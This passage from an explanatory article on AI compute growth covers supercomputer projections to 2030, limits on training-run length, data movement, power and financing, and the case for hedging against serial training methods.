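| Competing hardware | Microprocessors that improved about 50% a year | Slowly improving CPUs, and GPUs whose performance per dollar rises about 49% a year |
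| Source of money | DARPA and other agencies, with limited private investment | Computer games at first, then large companies' profits, investors and a growing share of AI revenue |

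## Models and projections of further growth

The easiest way to forecast the growth of parallel computing is to extend a past growth rate. Bell's forecasts of peak speed relied largely on the yearly improvement of chips and were nearly right. Because a growth rate doesn't show what might end the growth, researchers have also modelled specific limits, such as the money available, the longest training run worth doing, the time it takes to move data between chips, and the supply of electricity.

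### Extending the trend to 2030

Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus in March 2025 and applied their fitted growth rates up to June 2030. These rates multiply peak performance by 2.5 each year, the number of chips by 1.6, power by 2.0 and hardware cost by 1.9. The leading machine of 2030 would have 2 million chips and a peak of 2×10^22 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and would need 9 gigawatts of power. The hardware would cost $200 billion in 2025 dollars, and the buildings about $90 billion more. The machine's capacity would equal about 20 million H100s, roughly as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

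Pilz and colleagues also gave figures for the years in between, so the first part of the projection can already be checked. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the size of the largest site in mid-June 2026:

| | Projected, June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Projected, June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak on 16-bit numbers (FLOP/s) | 5×10^20 | about 1.1×10^21 | 1×10^21 |
| Chips | 300,000 | about 440,000 | 500,000 |
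| Power, including cooling | 600 MW | about 1,300 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $23–29 billion | $25 billion |

Some of the figures for Colossus 2 are derived from other figures. Epoch AI gives its speed as 2.2×10^21 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and its chips run about half as fast on 16-bit numbers. The computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts, and Epoch AI usually assumes that a site of this kind needs 1.4 times as much in total. The hardware cost is a rough share of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole site.

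Colossus 2 was therefore about twice as fast as projected, which at this growth rate puts it nine months to a year ahead. Pilz and colleagues had noted that using the growth rates of company machines alone would give higher figures. The projection depends only on the growth rates and the starting machine.

Construction plans suggest that the projection will hold until 2028. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, compared with the 3 million that Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2028. Such plans can slip. Epoch AI also expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to reach about 820,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but its *AI data centers updates* log records that step in October. The log also includes a cut in Epoch AI's estimate for a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million. But Epoch AI lists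 only sites where construction has begun, and Colossus 2 took less than 16 months to go from cleared land to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so a company could start building in early 2027 and still set a record in 2028.

Chip supply is unlikely to prevent a machine of the projected size from being built. Pilz and colleagues used an earlier estimate that chip production would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year, which gives between 7 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030. The machine's two million chips would be 1% to 27% of that year's production. Its projected cost of $200 billion also looks less extreme than it did in 2025, since Nvidia's data-center business now takes in that much in under six months.

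### Early predictions that money would run out

People had doubted much earlier that companies would pay for this kind of growth. When OpenAI's *AI and Compute* appeared in 2018, Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute replied that the doubling every 3.4 months came mostly from higher spending, since the computation a dollar could buy was doubling 4 to 12 times more slowly. As of early 2019, his argument implied that even companies the size of Google and Amazon could keep up the trend only until about 2021, or less long if they held their research budgets steady. His colleague Ben Garfinkel agreed and added that progress in AI could not continue at its current pace either.

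Carey was right that the trend could not last. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing 11.5-fold a year, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP by late 2021, but no known run had reached that level by mid-2026. He was also right about the chips, whose performance per dollar has recently grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. At that rate it doubles every 21 months, about six times the doubling time in *AI and Compute*.

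But spending kept rising. Google's entire research and development budget was a little over $20 billion at the time of these replies, and Colossus 2 alone has cost well over that. Companies gained access to far more money when they began treating the machines as industrial investments instead of research expenses. Growth in training compute slowed to four or five times a year but continued for years. Garfinkel's prediction about progress in AI remains untested because compute growth did not end as he expected.

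A limit like Carey's may be closer now. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to overtake the cash from their operations. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Epoch AI also estimated that investment in computing infrastructure had doubled to 1.4% of US GDP. If that investment grew by a factor of 1.7 a year for four more years, as spending on AI chips has recently, while the economy grew 5% a year in dollar terms, it would reach almost 10% of GDP. In August Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but that was before share prices fell in the autumn.

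### How long a training run should last

A developer can also do more computation by training for longer on the same machine. But a long run has to start early, so it uses worse chips and methods than a run that starts later.

Suppose a company wants to finish a model on a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve by a factor of G each year. A run of T years gains in proportion to its length but starts T years before the deadline, when everything was worse by a factor of G^T. Its value is therefore proportional to

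T / G^T

This is largest when T = 1 / ln G. Epoch AI estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year, and that chip performance for the same money improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. G is then 3 × 1.35 = 4.05, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's result.

| Length of the run | Value compared with the best length |
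|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 16 months | 79% |

The limit is gradual. A year-long run would lose only 6%, but a much longer one would be wasteful. If training times kept growing 1.4-fold a year, according to Pilz and colleagues, the largest runs would last 16 months in 2030, and a company could have a better model by the time such a run ended if it started later.

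Epoch AI calculates that the trend in training time will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead takes one year as the longest plausible run and expects developers to reach it around 2029. Once training time stops growing, training compute grows about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster. After three years, the slower rate leaves training compute lower by a factor of 2.7.

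There is little public evidence that training runs are already close to the limit. The trend implies that the largest runs now take more than seven months. The known runs of DeepSeek and Reflection AI were much shorter, but neither model was among the largest of its time. The estimate of 72 days for Grok 4 is also shorter, but it assumes that xAI used all of Colossus.

The rate at which training methods improve matters most in this model and is the least certain input. Epoch AI's range is 2- to 6-fold a year. If chips still improve 1.35-fold a year, the formula gives a best run length of 12 months at the low end of that range and less than 6 months at the high end. Runs should therefore get shorter if AI systems speed up research on training methods, and developers will then need more chips to do the same amount of computation. The model assumes that a developer cannot benefit from new chips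 or methods during a run. Epoch AI thinks engineers can add newly bought chips partway through, so it left budget growth out of the calculation.

### Limits from data movement and delays

If runs cannot get much longer, developers have to use more chips at once, and the chips have to exchange more data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month run could be with an unlimited number of chips. With H100 servers, runs above about 2×10^28 FLOP lose enough time to moving data that utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. No number of chips could finish a run above about 2×10^31 FLOP in three months.

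The second limit comes from work that has to happen in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's example model has 100 blocks of layers, and each block does two matrix multiplications on the forward pass and the equivalent of two more in sequence on the backward pass. One update of the parameters therefore takes at least 400 sequential multiplications. They found that even a tiny multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds on an Nvidia A100. They allowed 9 microseconds per multiplication to include the delay of messages between chips, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

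About 2.2 billion such updates fit in three months. If each processes a batch of 4 million tokens, the model can train on 8.7×10^15 tokens. A common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation is to use 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 4.4×10^14 parameters. Training would then take 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 2×10^31 FLOP.

For models without experts, the general formula is

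largest run ≈ 0.019 × (B × T / (L × t))² FLOP

where B is the batch size in tokens, T the training time in seconds, L the number of blocks and t the shortest possible delay per multiplication, in seconds. Doubling the batch size quadruples the limit, because the model can then learn from twice as many tokens and have twice as many parameters. Halving the number of blocks or the delay has the same effect.

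The lower limit, at which utilization begins to fall, has the same cause as the losses Bell calculated for his cubes of grid points. If a d-by-d piece of the parameter matrix is applied to b tokens at a time, the arithmetic is proportional to d²b but the communication only to db. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, a server with eight H100s needs a piece about 26,000 numbers wide to avoid being slowed by its network, and about 600 tokens at a time to avoid being slowed by its memory.

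Under these conditions, the largest efficient run would train a model with about 13 trillion parameters on 250 trillion tokens, using 2.4 million H100s. It would update the parameters eight times a second, compared with about once every six seconds for Llama 3. A developer could finish sooner by adding more chips, but each would contribute less. In a typical case, utilization is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips do four times as much work. Once delays become the limit, extra chips no longer speed up the run.

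### What would raise the limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several improvements to the hardware and one change in how batch size grows:

| Change | Utilization starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| H100 servers with their usual network | 2×10^28 FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1×10^29 FLOP |
| Links between servers as fast as those inside them | 4×10^29 FLOP |
| Both of these improvements | 5×10^31 FLOP |
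| Unlimited network speed, and delays ten times shorter | 9×10^31 FLOP |
| Usual H100 servers, with batch size growing as the cube root of compute | 3×10^33 FLOP |

Chip designers need to both speed up links and shorten delays, because faster links help only until delays become the limit, and shorter delays help little while links are slow. They have already made some progress on the links. Reflection AI's racks connect 72 GPUs at high speed, compared with eight in the servers that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. But those GPUs are also more than twice as fast, so they must receive data faster to avoid sitting idle. Engineers probably can't cut delays much more than tenfold with current technology, because after a tenfold cut, a message to another chip would take only a few times as long as reading the chip's own memory.

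Batch size affects the limits more than any of the hardware changes. In the standard case, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph let the critical batch size grow only as the sixth root of training compute, but the later experiments imply roughly the fourth root, which would put the limit between those in the first and last rows of the table. Meta already used batches of 16 million tokens for Llama 3, four times the 4 million in the worked example, and by the formula this alone raises both limits 16-fold. If the useful batch size levels off, as Merrill and colleagues' measurements suggest it might, later increases will be much smaller.

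The effect of model depth is even less certain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on it, so they inferred a rule from the shapes of published models, in which a tenfold larger model has about 1.9 times as many layers. Developers could build wider models with fewer layers, but nobody has measured well how much this would reduce quality. In their simulation, using many experts lowers the limits unless it also allows larger batches. The simulation also assumes that chips never fail and that the router always spreads tokens evenly among the experts, which makes the limits too high.

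Grok 4, the largest training run known in mid-2026, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. The point where utilization starts to fall is 40 times higher, at about 2×10^28 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that point in late 2027. All of Colossus 2, as it stood in June 2026, would do about 3.5×10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilization on 16-bit numbers, which is about a sixth of that amount.

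The machine that Pilz and colleagues project for 2030 would do about 6×10^28 FLOP in three months, three times the limit for efficient H100 runs. In nine months it would do 1.9×10^29 FLOP, close to the limit of 1.8×10^29 for a run of that length, because the limit grows with the square of the training time. Data movement should therefore cause only moderate losses before 2030, even with the cautious assumption about batch size. Funding may limit growth first, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

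### Electricity and training at several sites

Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main obstacle. The 9 gigawatts they projected for one machine in 2030 is about the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no existing industrial site uses that much. In early 2025 they knew of no data center campus above 1 gigawatt.

Companies have since built sites of that size, such as New Carlisle, and the power capacity of the largest site has grown a little faster than Pilz and colleagues projected. Epoch AI expects the largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to have about 2.26 gigawatts of computing equipment by mid-2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts with cooling. Pilz and colleagues projected 2 gigawatts for that date.

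The last two years of the projection are harder to believe. Power at the largest site would have to more than triple between 2028 and 2030 to get from Fairwater's level to 9 gigawatts. Current plans instead imply a slowdown, with power at the largest site taking about 16 months to double after November 2026. Some companies generate their own power to avoid waiting for the electricity grid. For Colossus 2, xAI put natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval faster there. Generating power this way speeds up construction, but a 9-gigawatt site would need about seven times as much power as Colossus 2 did in June 2026. Epoch AI estimated in July 2026 that all AI computing in the world drew tens of gigawatts, so the projected machine would need an amount of power equal to a large share of that total.

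A company that cannot get enough power in one place can divide a training run among several sites. According to Epoch AI, Google did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did it for GPT-4.5. Data parallelism suits this best, because the sites need to exchange gradients only once per update. If Meta had split Llama 3's training between two sites, each would have had to send the other 405 billion numbers about every six seconds. With 16-bit numbers, that is about 1.1 trillion bits a second, which optical fibres can carry. A signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, but tensor parallelism would be impractical over such distances because the chips would have to wait for messages in every layer.

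Traffic between sites grows quickly with model size. The 13-trillion-parameter model at Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit would update its parameters eight times a second. Two sites would then have to exchange about 1.6 quadrillion bits a second in each direction, roughly 1,500 times as much as for Llama 3. Larger batches would reduce this traffic by making updates less frequent. Training at several sites makes power easier to find, but it also makes batch size more important.

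Company-wide computing capacity has grown faster than that of the leading machine in Pilz and colleagues' trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025, and that its computing power grew about fourfold a year. If developers can combine sites efficiently, the largest training run could keep growing for a while after the largest site stops growing. Known examples show that sites can be combined, but not how much efficiency is lost.

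### Reinforcement learning and model use

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled training on a fixed collection of text. Developers now also do a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the outcomes, as in the second stage of Beam's training. Thousands of copies of a model can attempt different tasks without exchanging data until the next update, so this work is easy to divide among many groups of chips, which can be at different sites.

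Each attempt is still serial, because a language model produces one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. If an attempt takes an hour and the developer waits for every attempt to finish before updating the model, only about 2,200 updates fit in three months. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by updating the model while slower attempts are still running, but the model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself. More chips allow more attempts per update, so their benefit again depends on how much data an update can use.

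Serving users is easier to divide, since one user's request rarely depends on another's. But it requires different strengths from the chips. They have to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a chatbot and an agent that operates a computer can need very different amounts of memory capacity and memory speed for the same amount of arithmetic. The paper predicts that companies will combine several kinds of chips, memory and networks instead of using GPUs for everything, and gives Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example of a chip for running models.

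In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of how well chips run models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity to run AI agents, as measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of arithmetic capacity therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for agents. Projections in FLOP/s may understate how fast the use of AI can grow, although one year of data from a new index is not enough to establish a trend.

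Demand may grow even faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, but there were reports of unsold servers later in the year.

### A possible return to serial training

All of these projections assume that training will continue to benefit from many chips working at once. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the writer Gwern considers what would happen if it did not. Gwern thinks a shift towards search, in which models explore many possible solutions and learn from the best, would do owners of large data centers little harm. Search is easy to divide, so they would have overpaid by perhaps 20% to put all their GPUs in one place. A shift towards serial training would be much worse for them.

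Gwern describes several ways this could happen. Researchers might find a training algorithm that learns far more from each example but is hard to spread over many chips. They might return to recurrent networks, which process a text in order and, unlike transformers, cannot train on all its tokens at once. Or they might find that a model learns best from examples given one at a time, each chosen based on what it learned from the last. Large batches would then be nearly useless. A few dozen or a hundred GPUs could do the training, and the rest of a million-GPU data center would have to run older models or sit idle.

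The best hardware for such training would be a single very fast chip, and Gwern's main candidate is the wafer-sized chip made by Cerebras. Suppose it completed each update 50 times as fast as a GPU. If a company trained a model on it for six months, rivals using GPUs would need 25 years to do the same number of updates, and they could not catch up by buying more GPUs.

There is little evidence that training is moving in this direction. In the batch-size experiments, larger amounts of data made larger batches useful, and the largest known training runs have used more chips over time. Researchers also disagree about how better algorithms would affect training. One of Gwern's examples is a second-order method, which uses information about how the gradient changes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that such methods, if they became practical, might make training more parallel by allowing much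 larger batches.

Gwern puts the probability of a serial shift below 25%, but argues that a company spending more than $100 billion on GPUs should still insure itself against one. For more than $100 million, it could buy some of Cerebras's machines and the right to buy more later at an agreed price.
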